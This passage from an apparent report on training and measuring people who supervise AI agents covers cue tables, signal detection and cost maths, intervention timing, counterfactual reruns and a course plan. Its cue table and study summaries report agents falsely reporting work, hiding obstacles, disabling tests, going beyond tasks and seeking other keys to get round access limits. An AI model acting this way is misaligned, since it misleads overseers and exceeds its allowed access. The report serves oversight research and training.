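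The researchers then built a display organized around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. A clearer trace can apparently make people more confident without making them much more accurate, so an instructor should not rely on trainees' confidence to tell whether a new tool is working.

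### When people step in

These experiments mostly tested how people check finished work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies interventions during a run, using recordings of 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Participants stepped in when the agent made an error or got stuck in a loop, when a website was too complicated for it, and when it went against a preference, which they had often not mentioned. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might only realise that the brand mattered when they saw the agent choose one. Being better at spotting cues would not have helped the supervisor notice that problem earlier, though a more careful request might have prevented it.

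Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. The first rarely intervened, and the second intervened often and took turns with the agent. The third stepped in briefly and handed control back, and the fourth waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. The surveyed developers also differed in how much independence they gave an agent. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2%. People seem to have their own threshold for intervening, and they may not adjust it much to the stakes.

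Guo and colleagues also trained AI models to predict when a person would intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models learned when people do intervene, which may differ from when they should. An instructor who treated records of these interventions as the correct answers would be teaching trainees to repeat other people's habits, including their mistakes.

Some developers prefer to step in at set points. *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that would pass a review, which a check-in might not reveal.

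### Cues in a trace

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what supervisors might look for. It searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents doing delegated work in ways their users did not expect. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15%). Other complaints were that agents ignored instructions (13%), departed from the expected plan (12%), reported actions they had not taken (10%) and went beyond the task (8%).

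Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for points where a developer objected to what the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had given an inaccurate report of its own work. (An episode could count under more than one heading.)

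The table combines signs from these studies with examples from Anthropic's incident log. The reasons for doubt in the last column are mostly common sense.

| Cue | What may be wrong | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same fix keeps failing | The agent is stuck | Agents often work by trial and error, and the next attempt may succeed |
| The agent edits files unrelated to the request | The task is growing | A small repair may depend on a file that several parts of the program share |
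| The plan changes without explanation | The agent has dropped something the user approved | The old plan may have turned out to be impossible |
| The agent looks for other passwords or access keys after a refusal | It is getting round a limit on its access | The user may have provided a second key for this purpose |
| The agent skips a check or disables a test | It has got past a failure without fixing it | The test may be out of date |
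| The agent supplies a missing detail, such as which job to cancel | It has guessed wrongly | Every request leaves gaps, and many guesses are right |
| The agent reports success without showing a result | The work is unfinished | The work may be fine, while a report with passing tests may still hide a fault |
| Nothing happens for a long time | The agent has stalled | Some tests and downloads are slow |

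None of these studies measured how well the cues predict trouble. They collected cases in which something had gone wrong and did not count how often the same cues appear in sound runs. If 5% of runs were troubled, and repeated failures occurred in 60% of troubled runs and 50% of sound ones, then seeing repeated failures would raise the probability of trouble only from 5% to about 6%.

The studies also don't show how often agents recover by themselves, which matters a great deal for deciding when to stop one. Tang and colleagues report that 91% of the fixes visible in the logs came after the developer objected, and that the agent corrected itself in only 3%. But they counted a problem only if a developer had objected to it, so errors that an agent repaired before anyone complained would usually be missing from the data.

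The most serious failures may also be the hardest to spot. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples, and the users expected the types of failure they considered more severe, including getting round a security control, to be harder to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type, and their ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they do not measure what supervisors detect. If the ratings are right, someone who waits for an obvious sign will mostly catch the milder failures.

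### How agents differ from plants and aircraft

Agents can act faster than a person can follow, and how long they work varies widely. In Anthropic's February study, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A supervisor may therefore have to handle both quick exchanges and long, quiet periods of monitoring on the same day.

A supervisor can usually pause an agent, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight. Much of an agent's work is also easy to undo. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, though developers had caught all of these problems themselves. Supervisors of agents can therefore often wait for more evidence, as long as they know which actions cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

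The number of agents also matters. The fan-out formula for drones assumes each vehicle is independent, but two coding agents working on the same program can break each other's work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

Agent failures are also harder to learn in advance, because whether an agent has failed often depends on what the particular user wanted. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which would have been helpful if it had picked the right one. A sticking valve, by contrast, is faulty whoever is on duty, so a plant's operators can practise dealing with it.

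What supervisors need to look for may also change with each new model. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of problems involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses fell, while failures to follow instructions and inaccurate reports became a larger share. A supervisor who learned in early 2025 to look mainly for bad code would have needed new habits within about a year. An update can change an agent overnight, whereas airline pilots retrain when they move to a different type of aircraft.

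Unlike a pump or an autopilot, an agent also describes its own work in fluent prose. Supervisors use this account as a cue, but it may be getting less reliable. In late 2026, developers and government testers reported that newer models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning. Some models also more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A trace that shows no difficulty is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the work went smoothly. Supervisors can still open the files, run the program or look in the database, but the agent's account gives them little help in deciding which of these to check.

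## How skill at timing interventions can be measured

An instructor can use recorded runs with known outcomes to test whether a supervisor was right to step in, which session logs don't show. Trainees watch each recording as if it were live and mark where they would stop the agent, but the recording keeps playing.

Suppose two supervisors, A and B, watch the same 100 recorded runs, 10 of which end in failure. A stops 8 of the failing runs and 18 of the 90 sound ones. B stops 6 failing runs and 9 sound ones. A prevents more failures but also interrupts more good work, so a simple count cannot show which of them is more skilled.

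### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each run seems more or less alarming to the supervisor. In the theory's standard form, these impressions follow one bell curve for sound runs and another, equally wide but with a higher average, for failing runs. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response threshold, written c, is how alarming a run must seem before the supervisor stops it, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

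Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, which is the share of failing runs stopped, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound runs stopped:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

A has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a threshold (c) of 0. B's rates are 0.6 and 0.1, which give a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. A is slightly better at telling failing runs from sound ones, and B needs more evidence before stopping a run. By the same formulas, the two people who judged faces in the first section have sensitivities of 1.99 and 2.05, which differ only because of rounding, and thresholds of 0 and −1.03.

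Measuring only overall performance can miss such a difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of people making decisions with AI advice, warns that two designs can produce equal performance while shifting how much evidence people require. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the shift.

These figures are reliable only when they are based on many failing runs. With only ten, each d′ is uncertain by almost a full unit in either direction. If A's and B's errors were independent, an instructor would need more than 7,000 runs like these to be reasonably sure that a gap of 0.15 was real. If a supervisor stops all ten failing runs, d′ has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

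The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong for AI agents. Some failing runs are full of error messages and others show no obvious sign of trouble, so the impressions they give probably vary more than those from sound runs. d′ would then change with the threshold, making it unreliable for comparing a cautious supervisor with a bold one. Instructors can check this by asking trainees to rate how worried they are about each run, then using the ratings to work out how many hits and false alarms each person would have had at several thresholds.

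### Adding up the cost

Sensitivity treats a missed failure and an unnecessary stop only as errors, whatever harm they do. To include the harm, suppose that each stop costs 10 minutes, each missed failure costs 100, and each step of delay in stopping a failing run costs another 10:

total cost = 10 × stops + 100 × missed failures + 10 × steps of delay

Suppose also that A stops failing runs five steps after the evidence first justified it, and B only one step after.

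| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound runs stopped, out of 90 | 18 | 9 |
| Cost of stops | 260 | 150 |
| Cost of missed failures | 200 | 400 |
| Total without delay | 460 | 550 |
| Cost of delay | 400 | 60 |
| Total with delay | 860 | 610 |

Supervisor A does better if delay is harmless, and Supervisor B does better once each step of delay loses more than about 2.6 minutes. Both do better than someone who never stops a run or who stops every run immediately, since either policy would lose 1,000 minutes. But the ranking is fragile, because the two would have tied at 550 minutes before counting delay if A had missed one more failure.

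The calculation also shows whether a supervisor has chosen a sensible threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, what each outcome is worth and how sensitive the observer is. In the notation used here:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound runs ÷ failing runs) × (cost of stopping a sound run ÷ saving from stopping a failing run)]

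If we ignore delay, stopping a failing run saves 90 minutes, so the expression in square brackets is 9 × 10/90, or 1, and the best c is 0. A's c is already 0. B could reduce the time lost from 550 minutes to about 500 by stopping runs more readily, without getting better at reading traces. An instructor could probably teach that in an afternoon. The remaining 40-minute difference between A and B comes from sensitivity and may take much longer to close.

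Both supervisors, with false alarm rates of 20% for A and 10% for B, would be far too quick to stop in other settings. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested alarms for simulated robot arms. Stopping an arm meant resetting the task and starting again, while a failing arm that wasn't stopped carried on until a time limit. Stopping early saved so little that even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

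### When the delay begins

The delay in the example is the number of steps from the first sufficient cue to the supervisor's stop. The first sufficient cue is the step at which the evidence first justifies a stop under the stopping rule worked out earlier. If that cue comes at step *q* and the supervisor stops the run at step *s*, the delay is *s* − *q*. A negative delay means the stop was premature.

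The measured delay of an intervention can change considerably with the starting point chosen. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Runs typically became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. A supervisor who stopped such a run at step 17 would be one step late measured from the visible failure, five from the point where the run became unrecoverable, and ten from the error. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for all ten steps if nothing in the trace revealed the error, but it would also be odd to praise a one-step delay when the run could no longer be saved.

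The point of no return also depends on what the supervisor can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored failing robot runs to earlier moments and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it continued. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery movement was also available. Instructors should therefore compare trainees with the same controls.

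Premature stops should be counted separately, because d′ treats them as hits whenever the run later fails. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It tested automated monitors on coding-agent traces in which the agent began to do something forbidden at a known step. One monitor with 847 rules flagged 86% of these traces, but only 23% of its detections came within three steps after the violation began, compared with 24% for random timing. More than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

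An average delay can hide the same fault, because someone who stops one run six steps early and another six steps late has an average delay of zero. Reporting the share of premature stops separately and averaging only the remaining delays is better. A premature stop that happens to prevent a failure should still count as a success in the total cost, but not as evidence that the supervisor can read a trace.

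Delay and sensitivity also affect each other. A's slightly higher d′ might come from seeing more evidence, since A watched failing runs for longer than B before stopping them. An instructor could remove this advantage by freezing every recording at the same step and asking everyone for a decision. In a separate project, *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) assess automated monitors in a similar way, on progressively longer parts of the same traces. They point out that a monitor may score badly because the trace contains too little information, rather than because its method is weak. Gaube and colleagues note that people also monitor less well when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, so a supervisor who scores badly may just need a better display.

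### Why a fast response is not always a good one

Driving research has clearly shown that response time is a flawed measure of timing, though it seems the obvious one. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people supervised a simulated car on a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the steering developed a fault without an alarm, and the car began to drift. Depending on the severity of the fault, the car would leave the road in anywhere from just over two seconds to almost 20. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

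The researchers measured how many seconds remained before the car would leave the road at the moment the driver took over. This margin equals the time available at the start of the fault minus the response time. On average, it was 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 seconds for every second available, which gives these values:

| Time available | Response time | Margin at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 1.05 seconds |
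| 5 seconds | 2.87 seconds | 2.13 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 4.79 seconds | 3.21 seconds |

Drivers responded much more slowly to mild faults but were still safer. If an instructor ranked people by response time, those who happened to get mild faults would come last. For an AI agent, a comparable safety margin would be the number of steps left before an irreversible action.

Averages can also hide the slowest responses, which are the ones that lead to accidents. When participants had to listen for certain letters while supervising, their average margin shrank by only about a tenth of a second, and their responses became somewhat more variable. But in the researchers' model of a fault that leaves two seconds to respond, these changes raised the share of cars leaving the road from 1.3% to 4.4%. A report on a group of trainees should therefore show the whole range of responses.

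Each driver's margins also varied a lot from one trial to the next. Differences between a driver's own trials contributed about 61% of the predicted spread in margins, and differences between drivers about 35%. A single quick or slow response is therefore a poor measure of a person's skill.

### Runs in which the person never intervened

Response times are recorded only when a supervisor responds, so their average leaves out missed failures. A supervisor who stops five failing runs after two steps each and never stops another five averages two steps. One who stops the same five just as quickly and the other five after 12 steps averages seven, and looks worse despite having missed none.

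How to treat a run without an intervention depends on how the run ended:

- If the run was sound, leaving it alone was correct. It has no delay and counts towards a low false-alarm rate.
- If the run failed, the supervisor missed it, and the total cost should include the full cost of the failure.
- If the recording ended before any harm was done, the delay is censored, meaning that we know only that it was longer than the recording allowed.

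In the driving experiment, participants took over before the end in 85.6% of the analysed trials. The researchers treated the rest as censored, which kept the slow responses to mild faults in the analysis. A simple way to do this with agent runs is to plot the share of failing runs that the supervisor has not yet stopped at each step after the first sufficient cue. In the example above, the first supervisor's curve would fall to 50% after two steps and stay there, showing that the supervisor never stopped half of the failing runs.

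Mole and colleagues also removed the 2.5% of trials in which participants took over before the fault began. That makes sense when modelling how people respond to faults, but a test of skill should count these premature takeovers against the person. Every trial contained a fault, though some were negligible, so the experiment could not show how well drivers distinguish a faulty car from a sound one.

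### Do experts agree on when to step in?

A recording shows whether a run failed but not when someone should have stopped it. The usual solution is to ask experts to mark that moment, which works only if they agree on it.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators mark where they would intervene in a 56-action trace of a coding agent repairing an astronomy program. The annotators worked separately, using the same written instructions, which said that intervention should be the exception. They flagged eight, six and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

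Modgil measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.047. One pair of annotators had three marked actions in common, where chance would give about one, and another pair had none. In a first attempt, one annotator had asked for clarification at 53 of the 56 actions. Modgil discarded these marks and had the annotator start again with a clearer brief.

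A sample of three people and one trace is too small to establish how much supervisors disagree in general. Modgil later published an erratum about the paper's automated monitor, which modelled an agent's frustration, but the erratum does not affect the annotators' results.

Two features of the test probably made agreement look worse than it was. The agent struggled for a long time but eventually fixed the bug by itself, so there may have been no single moment when it needed help. The analysis also counted people as agreeing only if they flagged exactly the same action. Two supervisors who would stop the agent at actions 42 and 43 would count as disagreeing, though an employer would hardly care about the difference.

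Annotators agree much more when the event is definite, such as an agent breaking a rule, than when they must judge when an agent's flailing became bad enough to interrupt. The StepShield traces contained planted violations, such as sending secret data to an outside address, and reviewers' agreement about the step at which the violation began was 0.82 on a similar scale.

An instructor should be wary of marking trainees against one expert's answers. It would be fairer to ask several experts and accept any stop within a few steps of a moment most of them chose. If the experts remain split, the case is better suited to discussion than to a test.

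### Measuring expertise without an answer key

One index of expertise avoids the need for correct answers. It is known as the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, after a statistician and two psychologists, and rests on the idea that experts should give different judgments of different cases and the same judgment when they see a case again:

index = variation between ratings of different cases ÷ variation between repeated ratings of the same case

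Suppose two supervisors rate how urgently each of four runs needs intervention, from 0 to 10, and then rate the same runs again a week later.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 2, then 3 | 4, then 4 | 7, then 6 | 9, then 9 | 65 |
| Second supervisor | 2, then 6 | 6, then 4 | 5, then 8 | 9, then 6 | 1.0 |

The second supervisor's ratings of the same run differ about as much as their ratings of different runs, which suggests guessing. The index measures how much ratings differ between runs as well as how consistent they are, because someone who gave every run a 5 would be perfectly consistent but useless. Both kinds of variation are mean squares from an analysis of variance.

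A supervisor can score high on the index even if their judgments are wrong. Someone who rated every run by the length of its trace would distinguish between runs with perfect consistency, even if length had nothing to do with failure. The index is therefore better for identifying people who are not ready than for certifying those who are. Instructors would also need to disguise the repeated runs, perhaps by changing file names, so that people do not just repeat the ratings they remember.

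### What would have happened without the intervention

When supervisors stop a run at work, they do not see how it would have ended otherwise. If A supervised the 100 runs live, the log would show 26 stops and 74 runs left alone, two of which failed. It would not show that eight of the stops had prevented a failure and the other 18 had not.

Recordings only partly solve this problem, because each one shows a single ending, and an agent restarted from the same point can take a different course. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 failed runs in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and adjust stock. They chose runs in which the agent failed reliably. Yet when they returned to a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let it continue, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Stopping a run whose recording ends in failure may therefore interrupt one that had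 a fair chance of recovery.

Canale and Soulis scored AI models as supervisors by testing whether their interventions helped. Each model watched 87 runs by an AI agent and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. The researchers then restored the exact state before that action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The score was the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original, less five percentage points for the interruption. Intervening in a run that was already going well therefore lowered the model's score.

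The results also suggest that marking finished traces may test a different skill from supervising live ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at finding a useful correction after a failure, raising the agent's success rate by 45 points. When it supervised the same failing runs live, the gain was 31 points, the lowest of the five models. The other three models tested both ways showed no reliable difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

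Instructors could score human supervisors in the same way. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it with people. It would involve four steps:

1. Save the state of the agent and its files whenever a trainee intervenes, and at some moments when the trainee does nothing.
2. From each saved state, let many copies of the agent continue without help.
3. Let as many copies continue after the trainee's actual intervention, or an agreed standard one where the trainee did nothing.
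4. Compare the average results and subtract the cost of the interruption.

With 20 copies in each group, the difference between two success rates could be off by about 30 percentage points, and with 100 by about 14. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of saved states in coding agents, likewise found that single comparisons can change sign from one attempt to the next. Saving a state took about four seconds on average and restoring it about ten, so running the agents would probably account for most of the expense.

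Copies also have to start from the same state as the original, which can be hard to ensure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Although the saved files were identical, the copies departed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the researchers had not saved the position of the random number generator. The copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the mistake. Restoring the generator's position removed every difference.

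The method also needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems the agent works on. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, cannot be undone, and an instructor should not run 20 copies of an agent on a live database to see how many would damage it.

### Interventions that do harm

Reruns would also show whether an intervention made things worse. The earlier calculation assumed that stopping a sound run wastes 10 minutes and does no other harm. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small AI model monitored other agents and intervened when it predicted failure. About 94% of the time, it rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one. But its interventions, which undid an agent's last action or added a warning, lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions from 64% to 38%.

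Vasudev and colleagues explain this with two rates. The recovery rate *r* is the share of failing runs that succeed with the interventions, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful runs that fail because of them. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without help, then:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The interventions therefore help only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so more than 82% of runs had to be failing for the interventions to help. About 89% of runs were failing, and the success rate rose slightly.

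If a third of A's 18 unnecessary stops had derailed the agent, six more runs would have failed. A's lost time without delay would have risen from 460 minutes to 1,060, more than if A had never stopped a run. Measuring a supervisor's skill therefore has to include both when they stop the agent and what they tell it afterward.

### Labels made with hindsight

Developers of automated monitors face the same shortage of correct answers, because they need thousands of labelled examples. Vasudev and colleagues labelled each run by whether it succeeded, which is easy but does not show whether an intervention would have helped. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested the effect of intervening by continuing runs from the same point with different actions. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and giving up on the run was best in 48%, so two runs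 may be equally likely to fail even if only one can be saved.

Zhao and colleagues trained a monitor called HiSentinel on labels made with hindsight. An AI model read each proposed action and what happened next, then judged whether stepping in would have helped the agent finish the task. People checked the 2,252 suggested interventions and rejected 25.3% of them, often because the agent had already noticed its mistake and was correcting it. The monitor learned to make the same judgments without seeing what happened next.

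HiSentinel seems to work. A coding agent solved 22 of 50 tasks with HiSentinel monitoring it, compared with 15 without. Eight tasks changed from failure to success and one from success to failure. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are informed judgments, not measured differences in outcomes. The same applies to their review of the monitor's 242 interventions, which used only what was known before each intervention and classed 109 as helpful, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful.

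Hindsight labels would be easy enough to produce for a course with hundreds of exercises, but they could be unfair to trainees. Once a reviewer knows that a run ended badly, an odd command 20 steps earlier looks like an obvious warning. A reviewer who sees the trace only up to the moment of decision has the same information as the trainee. An instructor could use such reviewers for most exercises and check a sample with reruns, particularly exercises on which the reviewers disagree.

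### A first surprise can happen only once

Almost all of these measures need many runs per person, and a supervisor who has just seen ten failures expects another. But the Berlin experiments showed that people handle the first failure worst.

Mole and colleagues' participants each completed 192 trials, so their results describe drivers who were ready for a fault. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of requests to take over from automated cars, in which drivers who did not expect the request responded about a second slower than those who had experienced one before. When the researchers added a second to the responses in their own model, they found that more than three-quarters of the faults they considered on a typical bend of a rural road or motorway would end with the car leaving its lane.

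An instructor can measure a person's response to a first failure only once, so repeated trials can't reduce the effect of luck on that person's result. Researchers can instead test many people once each, as Anthropic did when it showed each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command. To have a good chance of detecting a course that cuts the share of people who miss their first failure from 80% to 50%, they would need about 40 trained people and 40 untrained people. Everyone should first supervise runs without faults for long enough to stop expecting trouble, and different people should be given different faults so that they can't warn one another. An employer could learn from such a test whether the course works, but one catch or miss is weak evidence about whether a particular supervisor is ready.

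## A training programme for people who oversee AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a course that teaches people when to interrupt an AI agent. Anyone designing such a course has to borrow from research on pilots, plant operators and robot supervisors, and from a few experiments in teaching people when to rely on an AI model's advice.

### Teaching people when to rely on an AI model

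In those experiments, the AI answers a question about one picture or one piece of text, and the person decides whether to accept the answer. Nothing unfolds over time, so the person never has to choose when to step in.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes an onboarding phase in which people practise on selected examples and get feedback before they start working with the AI. The method assumes that people first decide whether to rely on the AI, based on a rough idea of what it is good at, and it selects examples that should correct that idea. Participants in this early version had to describe for themselves where the AI was strong or weak. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

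In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore supplied the descriptions. Participants had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first had 25 people do the task alone and with the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar photographs in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group, for example as uncongested highways at night.

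Each group of photographs had its own lesson. Participants judged one photograph with the AI's answer on the screen, then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next they saw the description of the group, more photographs from it, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and advice on whether to use the AI's answer. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons with 50 people in each group and 20 photographs per person. They ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

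| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The trained participants did better than the AI alone, so they cannot have improved just by accepting its answers more often. This suggests the lessons improved their sensitivity, which a course for supervisors should also aim to do.

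However, it is unclear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with feedback but got no descriptions or advice, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups could easily be chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

The lessons made no difference on exam questions. The AI outscored unaided people by 20 points on these, so perhaps people rarely had good reason to overrule it. On-screen advice without lessons may have done harm, though that result could be chance (p = 0.10).

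In the closest thing to a training result with agents, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed more of a coding agent's silent faults after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions." Some of the improvement may have come from expecting faults, and that expectation would fade in a job where most work is sound. Seeing the results also did not make participants' confidence more accurate. On tasks with silent faults, it averaged 4.17 out of 5 before they saw the results and 4.09 afterwards.

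### Authority, time and a stop that works

Before training anyone, an employer should write down what each supervisor may stop and check that they are able to stop it. The framework by Gaube and colleagues is useful because it separates the conditions for monitoring an AI system from those for intervening. To monitor the system, people need cues to be available, and they must notice and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation, and the intervention has to be feasible at that moment.

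Training can help people notice cues, interpret them and carry out an intervention, but it cannot give them permission to act, more time or a working stop button.

It is easy to leave unclear who has the authority to intervene. For example, a programmer who notices a colleague's agent changing a live database may not know whether they can pause it without asking. When the researchers applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found that it had two official overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other.

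An employer can calculate whether a supervisor has enough time. If someone supervises five agents that each produce 12 prompts an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes, each hour's prompts would take two hours to check, and no course can fix that. Targets that reward quick approval make the problem worse, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing them. It also advises against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

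Trainees should also test the stop control. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an intervention should normally be a brief exception after which the system can resume. For example, a driver might pause an automatic parking system while children walk past, then let it finish. If the only control ends the agent's run and loses an hour of work, supervisors have good reason to hesitate. The test should take place in a sandbox and include checking whether the control halts a command that is already running.

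The written list has to cover each way the employer uses agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation has set up the agent as well as on the model, so two teams using the same model may need different instructions.

### The steps of the course

The evidence for each step comes from a different kind of work, and most of it is some way from AI agents.

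| Step | Main support | Distance from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the supervisor may stop | The framework by Gaube and colleagues | Not an experiment, and its worked examples are hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis |
| Teach cues from real failures | Pilots turned back earlier after a short course on weather cues | Far, because the pilots were flying by hand |
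| Freeze recordings and ask for predictions | Hints helped pilots diagnose autopilot failures | Moderate, because they supervised automation but got hints instead of making predictions |
| Plant every type of failure | Students who had met a failure were misled less often by a diagnostic aid | Moderate, because a few clicks were enough to check the aid |
| Add unfamiliar faults | Pilots who practised unpredictably coped better with a new combination of faults | Far, because the test was mainly of manual flying |
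| Include runs where waiting is right | People learned to time commands to a robot swarm | Moderate, because the swarm followed simple rules |
| Give feedback on outcome and timing | Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after seeing their results | Close, but everyone saw them and nobody had to time an intervention |
| Test again later | People who understood a simulated life-support system kept most of their speed for eight months | Far, because the system had not changed |

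**Cues.** Collections of incidents such as the 695 above can suggest cues, but an instructor also has to count how often each cue appears in the employer's own failing and sound runs. Suppose the agent edited an unrelated file in 15 of 50 failing runs (30%) and 20 of 200 sound ones (10%). The edit is then three times as common in failing runs. Trainees should learn that ratio along with the cue, since a bare list of warning signs would probably just make them stop more runs.

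**Freezes and predictions.** When the recording freezes, trainees write down what they expect the agent to do next. They also write down what the files should contain if the agent's account of its work is true, and then check. The instructor should also freeze recordings in which the agent does nothing wrong, or trainees will learn to treat a freeze as a sign of trouble. This is one of the less certain steps, because freezing a simulation to ask questions did little for beginners in the life-support experiments. It would make sense to drill the controls and the most common cues first, and to follow a wrong answer with a hint.

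People who have seen one function fail tend to become careful about that function only, so the course needs planted failures in everything supervisors rely on. The automated check should sometimes miss a dangerous command. The agent should sometimes give a convincing but wrong explanation, leave an obstacle it met out of its report, or deliver a faulty program that passes its tests.

**Unfamiliar faults.** The instructor can leave a few types of failure out of the lessons and use them only in later exercises. Otherwise, a good score may mean only that trainees have memorised the failures they were taught.

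In at least half of the training runs, the right choice should be to let the agent continue. Some of these runs should look bad for a while before the agent recovers. The instructor should also tell trainees how much rarer failures are in real work than in training.

**Feedback.** Trainees need to hear separately whether a stop was justified and whether it came at the right time.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching people to notice when their own attention is fading. Sixteen participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught one silent fault and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the fault they caught. Supervisors may therefore learn more from asking themselves "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than from asking "How confident am I?" The participants gave their ratings after finishing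 each task, however, and people may find it harder to judge their attention while they are working.

### One session on a coding agent

Suppose four trainees already know the controls and the main cues. They spend two hours watching recordings of an agent that maintains a shop's billing program. They treat each recording as if it were live, and can open the files and run tests in a sandbox.

The briefing takes ten minutes. The agent may edit the program and test it on a copy of the database, but it may not touch the live database. Trainees may pause, question or stop the agent without permission. A stop takes ten minutes of work, and a missed failure takes 100 minutes to repair. The instructor tells trainees that some runs are sound but not how many.

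| Run | What happens | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reword a message (5 minutes) | Nothing unusual | Leave it alone |
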